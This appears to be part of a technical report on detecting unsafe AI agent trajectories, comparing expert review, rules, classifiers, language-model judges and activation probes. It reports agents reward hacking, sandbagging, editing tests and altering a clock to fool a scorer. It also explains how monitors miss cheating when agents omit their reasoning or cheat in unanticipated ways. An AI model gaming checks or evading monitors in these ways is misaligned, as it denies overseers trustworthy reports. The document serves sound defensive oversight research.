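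During an evaluation, METR has time to review roughly 5% of runs. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors had a recall of 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. These figures come from comparisons with entirely benign transcripts, and performance fell when METR included transcripts showing some other kind of misbehaviour.

Some of the misses were obvious to a person. One agent had to make a program run faster, and it altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A monitor using OpenAI's o4-mini scored that transcript 0 and described the work as legitimate optimisation.

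METR warns against relying too much on these results. There are few natural examples, so the measurements are noisy, and the prompted examples may be easier to detect than real sandbagging. The labels also record attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an attempt.

Human reviewers, too, may miss skilful sandbagging, because the transcript can look just like the work of a weaker model. They could all wrongly agree that it was benign. METR suggests comparing a model's performance across tasks, because reading a single transcript may not be enough to expose sandbagging.

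### Whether expert labels are correct

The labels from a full review may be wrong, which makes the review less valuable. One way to test them is to have several people label the same trajectories independently. The studies below did this and also compared people with a language-model judge.

| Study | Question | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Did the agent stay within its safety limits? | 80.0% | 78.1% |
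| Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox* | Did the agent do the task correctly, without side effects? | kappa 0.78 | 86%, kappa 0.71 |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Did the agent complete the task? | 88.4% | 76–91%, depending on the judge |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Did the agent complete each subgoal? | 95.6% | 94.1% |

Only the first row is about safety. The others are about task success, and a failed task is usually harmless. Ma and colleagues' test comes closest to measuring safety, because an agent fails if it causes side effects, but an agent also fails if it misreads a number in a picture.

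The percentages are not directly comparable with the kappa values, which correct for agreement by chance. About half the trajectories in the study by Wang, Gu and colleagues were successes, so 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77. For the safety labels of Jia and colleagues, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 at most, assuming the two people in each pair marked about the same number unsafe.

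This suggests that people agree less about safety than about success, but the evidence is mixed. Jia and colleagues' annotators agreed even less often about how much progress the agent had made on its task (75.6% of trajectories), and they agreed on 83.1% about whether it had been too quick to refuse. In LPS-BENCH, the benchmark of computer-using agents described earlier, two people agreed on 97% of safety labels.

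How clearly the rule settles a case may matter more than whether the question concerns safety. LPS-BENCH has a written criterion for every task. Jia and colleagues also supplied a safety limit for each scenario, but some of their scenarios involve fine distinctions. In one, a shopping assistant had to find cheap office headsets, and the simulated user then asked it to put a more reputable brand first. The assistant complied. The judge labelled the trajectory unsafe because the assistant had changed its objective without confirmation, though another reader might say it was following the user's latest request.

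High agreement can also take a lot of preparation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used annotators with a degree and at least six months of relevant experience, tested their English and their knowledge of Linux, and checked their work on two sample tasks. A second person labelled each task independently, then discussed any differences with the annotator. The contractor had also removed tasks with unclear goals, which a team that has to label every trajectory in a dataset cannot do.

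### What near-human agreement means

GPT-5.4, the judge used by Jia and colleagues, agreed with individual people's labels 78.1% of the time, almost as often as the people agreed with each other. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, a judge can match only one of them. The 32 disputed trajectories therefore limited its possible agreement to 90%, so 78.1% is closer to the maximum than it first appears.

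On the other 128 trajectories, where both people gave the same label, the judge matched them on 109, or 85.2%. A third person who agreed with each of the first two 80% of the time would have matched them on 112. In this small sample, the judge did about as well as a third student would have.

Replacing the students with a judge could still make some mistakes harder to catch. Different people tend to make different mistakes, so a second reader can catch some of them. A single model applied to a million trajectories may repeat the same mistake wherever the same situation occurs, and adding more models may not help much if they share it. Jia and colleagues compared four language-model judges and found that most pairs agreed more than 85% of the time, which is more often than the people did.

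An overall agreement figure also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly failures passed or successes failed. The judge in Ma and colleagues disagreed with the majority of three experts on 14 of 100 trajectories. It passed 2 of the 56 that the experts failed, and failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at trajectories that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such trajectories were successes judged as failures. With an open Qwen model, 71 of 78 were failures judged as successes.

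Judges can also be much worse on one question than on another. The best judge overall in Wang, Zhang and colleagues was nearly as accurate as a person at deciding whether an agent had completed a subgoal. But it was far worse at recognising infeasible subgoals, which a team that measured only completion would have missed. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%.

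### What reviewer errors do to a full review

If two reviewers agree 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, each is wrong on about 11% of trajectories. Adding a second reviewer, and a third to break ties, would reduce this to about 3.5% at a little over twice the cost. The improvement would be smaller if the errors came from an ambiguous rule, because all three reviewers would tend to misread it the same way.

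Most trajectories in a real dataset should be easier to judge than scenarios designed to tempt an agent, so reviewers should make fewer errors. But even a low error rate matters when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1% of the million trajectories are unsafe, and that reviewers find 90% of these and wrongly flag 1% of the safe ones. They would flag 9,000 unsafe trajectories and 9,900 safe ones, so more than half of the unsafe labels from a $10 million review would be wrong.

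Reviewing all 18,900 flagged trajectories a second time would cost only about $190,000 and would remove many of the false positives, but it would not find the 1,000 unsafe trajectories that the reviewers missed. That would require rereading the trajectories labelled safe, which make up about 98% of the dataset.

### When full review is worth the cost

The cost may not be an obstacle for a small dataset. Reviewing the 10,000 attempts in the robot training run described earlier would cost $100,000 at the assumed rate and take one person less than a year. Building and testing a detector also takes skilled labour, so a team that needs labels for only one small dataset may save little by automating the review.

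Full review is also easier to justify when a single missed case could do great damage. If five trajectories in a million show a severe harm, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing even one. Reviewers who read everything could find all five, at a cost of at least $2 million per case, but they can also miss some, especially if they have to skim. The expense would be reasonable only if a policy that had learned the behaviour could do damage greater than that cost, and if a cheaper search was unlikely to find the cases.

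Reviewers can notice kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to search for. While labelling MALT, METR's reviewers found models writing fixed answers into their code and models remarking that they were in a test, and METR added labels for both. A keyword search or a narrowly worded instruction to a judge could have missed these. But if reviewers discover a new category halfway through the million-trajectory example, rereading the first half to add the new label would cost another $5 million, so it makes sense to look for new categories in a smaller sample first.

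A team that plans to label most trajectories with a detector still needs some expert labels to test it against. People reviewed 2,690 trajectories for MALT. At the assumed rate, having one expert review each of that many trajectories would cost about $27,000. Having two experts review each one, with a third to settle disputes, would cost about $59,000.

Finding enough unsafe examples is the expensive part. If 1% of trajectories are unsafe, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 random ones to find 100, which would cost $100,000 for a single pass. METR reduced this cost by searching for suspicious transcripts and by prompting models to misbehave. But its reference set therefore contains mostly misbehaviour that METR already knew how to find or produce, so a detector could do well on that set and still miss other kinds.

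## Building and testing a detector

Written rules, trained classifiers, language-model judges and activation probes cost far less than expert review, and some have near-perfect scores on published tests. But a detector that does well on one set of trajectories may do much worse on another, so a team has to test it on the data it will label.

### Written rules

A written rule is a short program that searches each record for a specific act. It needs no labelled examples and always gives the same answer for the same record, but it can find only what its writer thought of.

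*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studied an agent that matched customer orders to delivery records. The agent could see a completion score, and there were two known ways to raise it without doing the work. The agent tried at least one of them in 14 of 60 episodes, and a check with one rule for each caught all 14. The check also flagged only 1 of 35 episodes in which the agent failed through honest mistakes. The labels came from the same two definitions as the rules, which makes this result less impressive. The check caught none of 25 later episodes in which a scripted agent inflated its score in a way that neither rule covered.

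Rules can also use information that never appears in a transcript, such as the host machine's log of what reached the scoring program. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic checks on such logs with language-model audits of ambiguous events. In a small comparison, this system was 96% accurate at distinguishing agents that had cheated from agents that could have but did not, compared with 36% for a detector that read only the transcript. This approach requires logs recorded while the agent ran.

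### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Other detectors usually output a score, and the team chooses a threshold above which a trajectory counts as unsafe. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also reduces recall. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC, the measure that METR reported for its monitors, is the area under that curve. With ties counted as half, it equals

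AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of a random unsafe trajectory and a random safe one. Suppose that two unsafe trajectories score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unsafe trajectory has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the base rate or the choice of threshold. But a detector with a high AUROC can be useless at the one threshold a team will use. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested an activation probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in its tool results. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases.

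The way Gao counted alarms probably explains part of this. Each case contained ten attempts at the same task. Gao calculated the AUROC over individual attempts but applied the 5% limit to whole cases. If every safe attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a case with ten safe attempts would have a 40% chance of at least one. Keeping the rate for whole cases at 5% therefore required a much stricter threshold.

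### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled trajectories. A simple one might count words or record features of the code, such as whether the agent changed a test, and learn how much weight to give each. More complex classifiers are language models fine-tuned on the labelled trajectories.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on short trajectories in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. The full dataset has 173,561 trajectories. The agent's instructions encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, and it cheated in about a fifth of the trajectories. GPT-5.4 judged most of them, and a simple rule labelled the rest as safe. A person with a language model's help checked 305 of the labels and agreed with 97%.

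Jiang and colleagues trained the classifiers and probes on 375 problems and tested them on 315 others. They calculated AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a detector could not score well just by recognising which problems were easy to cheat on. The agent could edit the tests in some problems but not in others.

| Detector | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, locked tests | Added time per trajectory |
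|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using 15 features of code structure | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.4 ms |
| The same, with 7 features for copied test values | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
| Classifier using word frequencies | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.8 ms |
| CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code | 0.981 | 0.945 | 11.3 ms |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge, without training | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
| Single activation probe, with no extra run of the model | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
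| Activation probes combined with the 22 features | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |

The 15-feature classifier detected cheating very well when the agent could edit the tests, but did no better than chance when it could not. Nearly all the cheating on editable tests involved changing them, so the classifier probably relied on signs of those changes. The seven extra features fixed most of the problem, but somebody had to know about the other kind of cheating to add them.

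The choice of training labels matters even more. Jiang and colleagues trained one set of detectors to recognise any attempt to cheat, and another to recognise only attempts that fooled the visible tests, with every failed attempt labelled as safe. On problems with editable tests, the first set detected attempts with AUROCs of 0.946 to 0.998, while the second set scored between 0.133 and 0.650. All but one of the detectors in the second set scored below 0.5, so they usually ranked an attempt to cheat as less suspicious than honest work. The exact figures are uncertain because there were few successful exploits to learn from, and 80% of those in the test data came from three problems. The gap between the two sets was much smaller when the tests were locked.

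### Language-model judges

A judge receives the labelling rule and the transcript, and returns a verdict or a probability that the behaviour was unsafe. It needs no training examples, and the team can change the definition by editing the prompt. However, small changes to the prompt or the model can change its verdicts considerably.

Kezendirane gave the order-matching transcripts to a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. With one prompt, it caught 13 of the 14 attempts to manipulate the score but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 with the second prompt and flagged one honest failure. Adding a computer-generated summary of what each action had changed doubled the small model's false alarms on honest failures under the first prompt and reduced the number of attempts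 that Gemini caught.

Neither judge handled unfamiliar manipulation well. In the 25 scripted episodes that the rules had missed, the agent raised its score by doing work that nobody had requested. Gemini flagged none of them under any of four set-ups, even though one of its prompts defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress, and 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra work. The small model, given the full record, flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar-looking honest episodes, but every explanation described something that had not happened. A reviewer who checked those explanations could easily dismiss a correct flag.

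These results come from one artificial task with few examples. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested judges on TRACE, a broader set of 517 coding trajectories covering 54 types of reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score (averaged over the safe and unsafe classes) of 45% when given one trajectory at a time and 63% when given several together.

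Judges did better when a group contained more safe trajectories, which gave them normal behaviour to compare with. They had more trouble with cheating that depended on the meaning of the task than with cheating visible in the form of the code. Reinforcement learning datasets often contain many attempts at the same task, so the attempts would be easy to group, although a group of long transcripts may not fit into one prompt.

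### Activation probes

As a language model reads or writes, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. A simple probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and averages the results:

score = b + (1/n) Σ w · x_j,

where x_j is the activation for token j, n is the number of tokens, and w and b come from training on labelled examples. The probe is cheap because the agent has already calculated the activations in the course of its work.

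An average works badly when a short unsafe passage sits inside a long trajectory, because thousands of ordinary tokens dilute its effect. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. Probes that used the highest token scores instead of an average worked better. The single probe in the table above uses the mean of the eight highest scores.

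Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting user prompts that sought help with cyberattacks. Their best probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the judge the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores produced fewer errors than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. They did not test the probes on agent trajectories.

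A probe also requires access to the model's internal activations, so anyone who has only transcripts from a commercial model cannot use one. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, storing the activations from a single layer would take about 410 megabytes for a trajectory of 50,000 tokens, and 410 terabytes for a million such trajectories. Keeping only the probe's scores is more practical, but then anyone who trains a new probe has to run the old transcripts through the model again.

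### What the computing costs

The cost of a language-model judge is approximately

cost = number of trajectories × tokens per trajectory × price per token.

If each trajectory has 50,000 tokens and input tokens cost $0.30 per million, running the judge on one trajectory costs 1.5 cents, and running it on a million costs $15,000. One expert review of each would cost $10 million under the earlier assumptions. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but the judge's written verdict adds only a little to the total because it is short compared with the transcript.

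| Tokens per trajectory | Price per million tokens | Cost for 1,000,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $0.30 | $15,000 |
| 250,000 | $0.30 | $75,000 |
| 50,000 | $3.00 | $150,000 |
| 250,000 | $3.00 | $750,000 |

The longer length is roughly that of a million-character transcript. Teams can save money by showing the judge less, but they may leave out the unsafe step. In *MCAIR* (2026), a judge used about 1,200 tokens per episode to read the final answer and about 5,000 to read the whole trajectory.

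Each of those calls took between one and three seconds, while scoring with a probe took less than 0.2 milliseconds. At two seconds each, a million calls would take 23 days in sequence, but under six hours with 100 running in parallel. A judge is therefore fast and cheap enough to label a fixed dataset. Probes and simple classifiers are more attractive during ongoing training, when new trajectories need labels before every update.

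### Six judges on six datasets

Most tests of detectors use a single dataset. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put eleven public datasets into a common format, with 92,761 rows and six categories of behaviour. They tested six language models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. Each example was a task and one model's response, which could be a long trajectory with many tool calls. They left out examples over 32,000 tokens. The judges had no additional training and rated the probability of reward hacking in each example from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold. One run through the examples cost less than $5 per judge, or under a tenth of a cent per example.

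The last two columns separate MALT, METR's reviewed dataset, and TRACE from the other four. These two contain the long trajectories with tool use.

| Judge | Pooled AUROC | False positive rate | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (not tested on MALT) | 0.960 | 9.4% | – | – |
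| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Four of the five judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the long tool-use trajectories in MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets. Their recall fell by 25 to 28 points. Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC was 0.878 on MALT and TRACE, compared with 0.978 on the other datasets.

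The pooled AUROC of 0.962 hides this drop because it compares every unsafe example with every safe one, whichever dataset they came from. MALT and TRACE supply 19% of the examples, but both examples come from these two datasets in only about 3.5% of the pairs. If Qwen 3.5 Flash had ranked those pairs at random and all others as before, its pooled AUROC would have fallen by only about 0.013. Anyone who wants to use a detector on long coding trajectories needs to see its score on those trajectories alone.

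Choosing a judge by its pooled AUROC could also be a mistake. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest pooled AUROC but the highest accuracy on MALT and TRACE. It gave high scores to many harmless responses, especially in the other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a higher AUROC than GPT-5 Nano on the long trajectories (0.902 compared with 0.871), so it might have been more accurate on them with a different threshold.

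The datasets also differ in their tasks, labels and kinds of cheating, so the gap does not prove that length or tool use makes cheating harder to detect. Deshpande and colleagues asked for subtle cheating in TRACE, and for safe trajectories that take effort to recognise as safe, which probably explains some of the gap.

Accuracy also varied with the type of behaviour. The four stronger judges with complete results were at least 98% accurate on cases where a model might have altered the code that calculates its reward. On cases of interference with the test environment, they were 54% to 72% accurate, although there were at most 43 examples. The largest category, with 2,261 examples, contained responses written to suit a scoring formula, such as a letter full of superlatives. These responses dominate the average accuracy, so it is of little use to a team worried about agents damaging their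 environment.

### Input format and fine-tuning

Quan and colleagues also changed what the judges could read. Removing the agent's reasoning raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. It lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash, tested on a different set of 800 examples, from 0.977 to 0.950, and made no difference for GPT-5 Nano. All three did much worse when they could read only the reasoning.

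Another approach is to have a model quote the most suspicious passages and then judge only those. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.958 when it chose the passages itself, but only 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose them. Using a cheap model to shorten transcripts for an expensive judge can therefore lower the judge's score substantially.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on labelled examples, had uneven results. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each had been the test set. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. The score improved on five datasets, including MALT (0.881 to 0.937) and TRACE (0.716 to 0.742), but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks with scoring rules that are easy to game. The trained model was also much more confident in some of its errors. A separate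 attempt with reinforcement learning avoided the drop on School of Reward Hacks, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The fine-tuned model's AUROC was 0.997 when the training and test examples came from the same six datasets. A team that tested only in this way would expect almost perfect detection, but the model could perform much worse on data from a new source. The results for long trajectories are also hard to interpret, because the training method removed the middle of any input longer than 4,096 tokens.

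### Detection without the agent's reasoning

Judges often rely on what an agent writes about its plans. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 3,632 trajectories in which agents passed a task's checks without solving it as intended. The agents had been told to look for such shortcuts. GPT-5.4 scored three versions of each trajectory, and the researchers compared the scores with those of 2,352 legitimate runs.

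| What the judge read | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of cheating | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Only actions and observations | 0.92 | 0.44 |

AUROC fell by only 0.05 between the first and last rows, but recall at a 5% false positive rate almost halved. At that threshold, the judge would miss 56% of the cheating if the agents wrote nothing about it. The researchers altered only the cheating trajectories and kept the reasoning in the legitimate runs in all three comparisons, so the false positive rate does not measure how often the judge would flag honest agents that wrote no reasoning. The drop in recall could therefore be smaller or larger in a real dataset.

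A team can run the same check on its own data by removing the reasoning from every trajectory in a test set and rerunning the detector. A large fall in recall would mean the detector depends on agents describing their actions, which they may stop doing as training proceeds.

### How many trajectories a detector flags

About half the examples in the datasets that Quan and colleagues used show reward hacking. On those datasets, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of 95%. Real datasets usually contain far less reward hacking. Even the agents that Jiang and colleagues studied cheated in only about 1% of trajectories when the tests were locked and the instructions no longer encouraged cheating.

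Suppose that 1% of a million trajectories, or 10,000, are unsafe. The same detector flags 9,000 of them and misses 1,000. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 safe trajectories, or 49,500, so its precision is only about 15% (9,000 of 58,500).

The next table varies the two error rates. It first pairs an assumed recall of 90% with the lowest and highest false positive rates from the six judges, then uses the recall that Bercovich and colleagues measured without the agent's reasoning. The last column assumes one expert reads each flagged trajectory, at $10 per trajectory.

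| Recall | False positive rate | Flagged | Precision | Unsafe but missed | Cost of reading the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 30,780 | 29% | 1,000 | $308,000 |
| 90% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% | 1,000 | $585,000 |
| 90% | 35.3% | 358,470 | 2.5% | 1,000 | $3.6 million |
| 44% | 5% | 53,900 | 8% | 5,600 | $539,000 |

In every row, reading the flags costs far more than the $15,000 cost of running the judge. A more expensive judge could therefore save money overall if it reduced false positives. In the second row, paying ten times as much for the judge would add $135,000, but lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 2.2% would save about $277,000 in reading costs. The number of flags can also be misleading, since the last row has slightly fewer flags than the second but more than five times as many missed cases.

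### Testing a detector on the data it will label

The test set should contain expert-reviewed trajectories from the same source as the data, with the same kinds of task and agent. The team needs to split it into one part for adjusting the prompt, training any classifier and choosing the threshold, and another for measuring the final result. All attempts at the same task should go in the same part, because otherwise the detector could score well by recognising a task it has already seen.

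A random sample of 1,000 trajectories is enough to estimate a 5% false positive rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Measuring recall takes more unsafe trajectories than such a sample is likely to contain. With 100 unsafe trajectories, the team could estimate a recall of 90% to within about six points. Most of them will probably come from searches, which favour familiar kinds of misbehaviour, so the team should report recall separately for those found by random sampling.

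Gao calculates the smallest sample that can support a limit on false alarms. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the false alarm rate to 5%, a team needs at least 59 independent safe cases, because the chance that all 59 fall outside the highest-scoring 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A limit of 1% requires 299. Repeated attempts at one task do not count as independent cases. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent cases, so the right decision was to set no threshold. Even when a sample meets the minimum, recall could still be close to zero.

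The team should then break down the results by source, length and category of unsafe behaviour, and give the number of examples behind each figure. If a category has only five examples and the detector catches them all, its true recall could still be as low as 55%, since a detector with that recall would catch all five about once in 20 tries. The safe trajectories should include plenty of honest failures, because a detector tested only on clean successes may still flag every agent that makes a mistake.

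A team can set the threshold according to how many trajectories it can pay experts to read. If it has $200,000 to spend on the million trajectories, enough for 20,000 expert readings, it sorts all the trajectories by score and flags the top 20,000. It then uses the test set to measure recall at that threshold. If recall is 60%, the experts would receive about 6,000 unsafe trajectories and 14,000 safe ones, and the detector would miss about 4,000 unsafe ones.

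The team can use the same test set to decide whether to pay for more reading. If flagging 58,500 trajectories would raise recall to 90%, the additional reading would cost $385,000 and find another 3,000 unsafe trajectories, at about $128 each, compared with about $33 each for the first 6,000. Whether the extra cases are worth the higher price depends on how much harm they could do in training.

A threshold chosen on one batch may flag a very different number of trajectories in the next. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, thresholds meant to produce false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0% of new cases. When data arrives continuously, the team can run the detector on the first few thousand trajectories in each new batch and count the flags before assigning reviewers.

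## Deciding which trajectories people review

When only 1% of trajectories are unsafe, most of the flags from even a good detector are wrong. People can correct them by reading the flagged trajectories and leaving most of the others alone. A combined procedure has four parts:

1. A cheap detector with a low threshold checks every trajectory and flags anything that might be unsafe.
2. A stronger, more expensive detector rereads the flagged trajectories and clears some of them.
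3. People read the rest and assign the final labels.
4. People also read an audit sample from the trajectories that the detectors labelled safe, to estimate how many unsafe ones got through.

Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* that human review worked best when people saw only cases that a monitor had flagged. This raised recall by about 15% at a 1% false positive rate. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a similar sequence to filter out misuse of their models, running an activation probe first and a language model second.

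### What each threshold trades

The first threshold determines how many unsafe trajectories the cheap detector sends to the second detector. An unsafe trajectory that scores below it enters the dataset labelled safe, and nobody will review it unless it falls in the audit sample. Lowering the threshold sends more trajectories to the second detector, but the added cost is small if each reading costs 15 cents, even though that is ten times the cost of the first detector's.

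The second threshold controls how much people have to read. A false positive costs $10 at this stage, so the second detector has to be more selective than the first. If it is too selective, it will clear unsafe trajectories that the first detector flagged.

The labelling rule acts as a third threshold because it determines how reviewers handle doubtful cases. If reviewers label these cases unsafe, they will miss fewer unsafe trajectories but produce more false positives. Leaving them out of training avoids both errors but loses some data.

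In staged review, a trajectory gets an unsafe label only if every stage flags it, so adding a stage without changing the others can lower recall but never raise it. The layers of protection in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which include isolated test environments and monitoring, work differently because if one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm.

### Full and combined review compared

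In the assumed dataset of a million trajectories, 10,000 are unsafe. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 58,500 trajectories. Reading them takes people 9,750 hours and costs $585,000, and running the detector adds $15,000.

Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the unsafe trajectories they read and wrongly label 2% of the safe ones unsafe (up from 1% in the earlier costing of a full review). Suppose also that their errors are independent of the detector's.

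| | Full review | Detector, then people |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories people read | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |
| Cost | $10 million | $600,000 |
| Unsafe trajectories labelled unsafe | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Safe trajectories labelled unsafe | 19,800 | 990 |
| Precision | 31% | 89% |
| Unsafe trajectories missed | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The combination labels fewer safe trajectories as unsafe, because the detector and a reviewer both have to make that mistake. The chance of this is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%. But it also misses more unsafe trajectories, because both have to recognise them, and the chance of that is 90% × 90%, or 81%. The detector misses 1,000 unsafe trajectories, and the reviewers then miss 900 of the 9,000 that it flagged.

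Full review finds those 900 for an extra $9.4 million, or about $10,400 each, but it also produces 18,810 more false positives. To remove most of them, a second person could reread all 28,800 trajectories labelled unsafe, for $288,000. With the same error rates, this would leave 8,100 correct labels and 396 false positives. The combination achieves close to the same result for about a seventeenth of the total cost.

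The better set of labels depends on how the team uses them. If it drops flagged trajectories from training, losing 19,800 of the 990,000 safe ones hardly matters, and full review has the advantage of catching 900 more unsafe ones. If it penalises flagged trajectories, more than two-thirds of the penalties from a single full review would fall on safe trajectories.

### Adding a second detector

Suppose the team now puts a stronger judge between the detector and the people, and it flags 95% of the unsafe trajectories it reads and 20% of the safe ones. Running it on the 58,500 trajectories flagged by the detector costs about $8,800. The 20% figure is high because the judge reads only safe trajectories that the detector has already misclassified.

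| Procedure | People read | Total cost | Correct unsafe labels | False positives | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, then people | 58,500 | $600,000 | 8,100 | 990 | 1,900 |
| With a second detector | 18,450 | $208,000 | 7,695 | 198 | 2,305 |
| With a second detector and a lower first threshold | 38,915 | $428,000 | 8,294 | 594 | 1,706 |

The second detector saves $392,000 but loses 405 correct labels. In the last row, part of the saving goes towards a lower first threshold, which is assumed to give the cheap detector 97% recall and a 15% false positive rate. The cheap detector then flags 158,200 trajectories, but the second detector clears three-quarters of them before anyone reads them. This version costs less than sending every flag to people, finds more unsafe trajectories and has fewer false positives.

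Using a second detector works only if it does well on the flagged trajectories it receives. If its recall were 80% instead of 95%, even the version with the lower first threshold would have about 6,980 correct labels, compared with 8,100 from sending every flag to people. The team therefore has to test the second detector on flagged trajectories, since it could do much better on a random sample.

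### Information that is not in the transcript

A second detector can also do better because it has more information. Snowflake, a cloud data software company, describes a two-stage system that it runs on its own employees' agents. A small model screens each trajectory, and a stronger model rereads the flagged ones with added context, such as the user's role and permissions.

In one trial, the system processed about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to test the company's systems by attacking them. It initially found risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts after taking account of what they had permission to do. This context removed the false positives, but the trial doesn't show whether the system would have noticed someone exceeding their permission.

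In a second trial, the system checked about 12,000 trajectories from engineers doing ordinary work and flagged three people. One flag was correct, because an agent had ended a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by software development that looked like an attempt to map a network.

Human reviewers need the same context. In a separate exercise, Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions flagged by a detector that focuses on people who misuse agents for cyberattacks.

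| Reviewers' finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flags were confirmed detections, and precision would still be just 8% if all 28 unresolved cases turned out to be real. Most of the flagged sessions were legitimate work that involved the same actions as an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing the company's defences. Snowflake found that neither the type of action nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

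At the assumed $10 per review, each confirmed detection would have cost about $290, compared with $72 for each correct label in the assumed dataset. The real cost was probably higher, since reviewers also checked the original request, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome. Snowflake warns against treating these results as a measure of accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions and the reviewers used a conservative standard. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it also doesn't measure recall.

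Snowflake's system keeps technical failures separate from safe verdicts. If a model returns an empty or malformed answer, the session stays in the queue or goes on a list of exceptions. Without this separation in a training dataset of a million trajectories, if a judge crashed on the longest 2% and the software recorded no flag, 20,000 trajectories would enter training as safe without any check.

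### When detectors and reviewers make the same mistakes

The calculations above assumed independent errors, but a trajectory that misleads a language model may mislead a person for the same reason. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports an example from an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI. A coding agent submits its work with its own account of what it did and why, and human reviewers tend to accept that account. A language model judge reading the same account could accept it too.

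If detectors and people misjudge the same safe trajectories, the combined labels contain more false positives. For example, if reviewers wrongly labelled 10% of the safe trajectories that the detector flagged, instead of 2%, the number of false positives would rise from 990 to 4,950 and precision would fall from 89% to 62%.

Suppose that reviewers would overlook exactly the 1,000 unsafe trajectories that the detector missed. They would recognise all 9,000 unsafe trajectories among the flags, so the combination would miss 1,000 instead of 1,900. Full review would miss the same 1,000, so it would bring no benefit over the combination. But an audit by the same reviewers would find no missed cases, and the team would wrongly conclude that the detector had caught everything.

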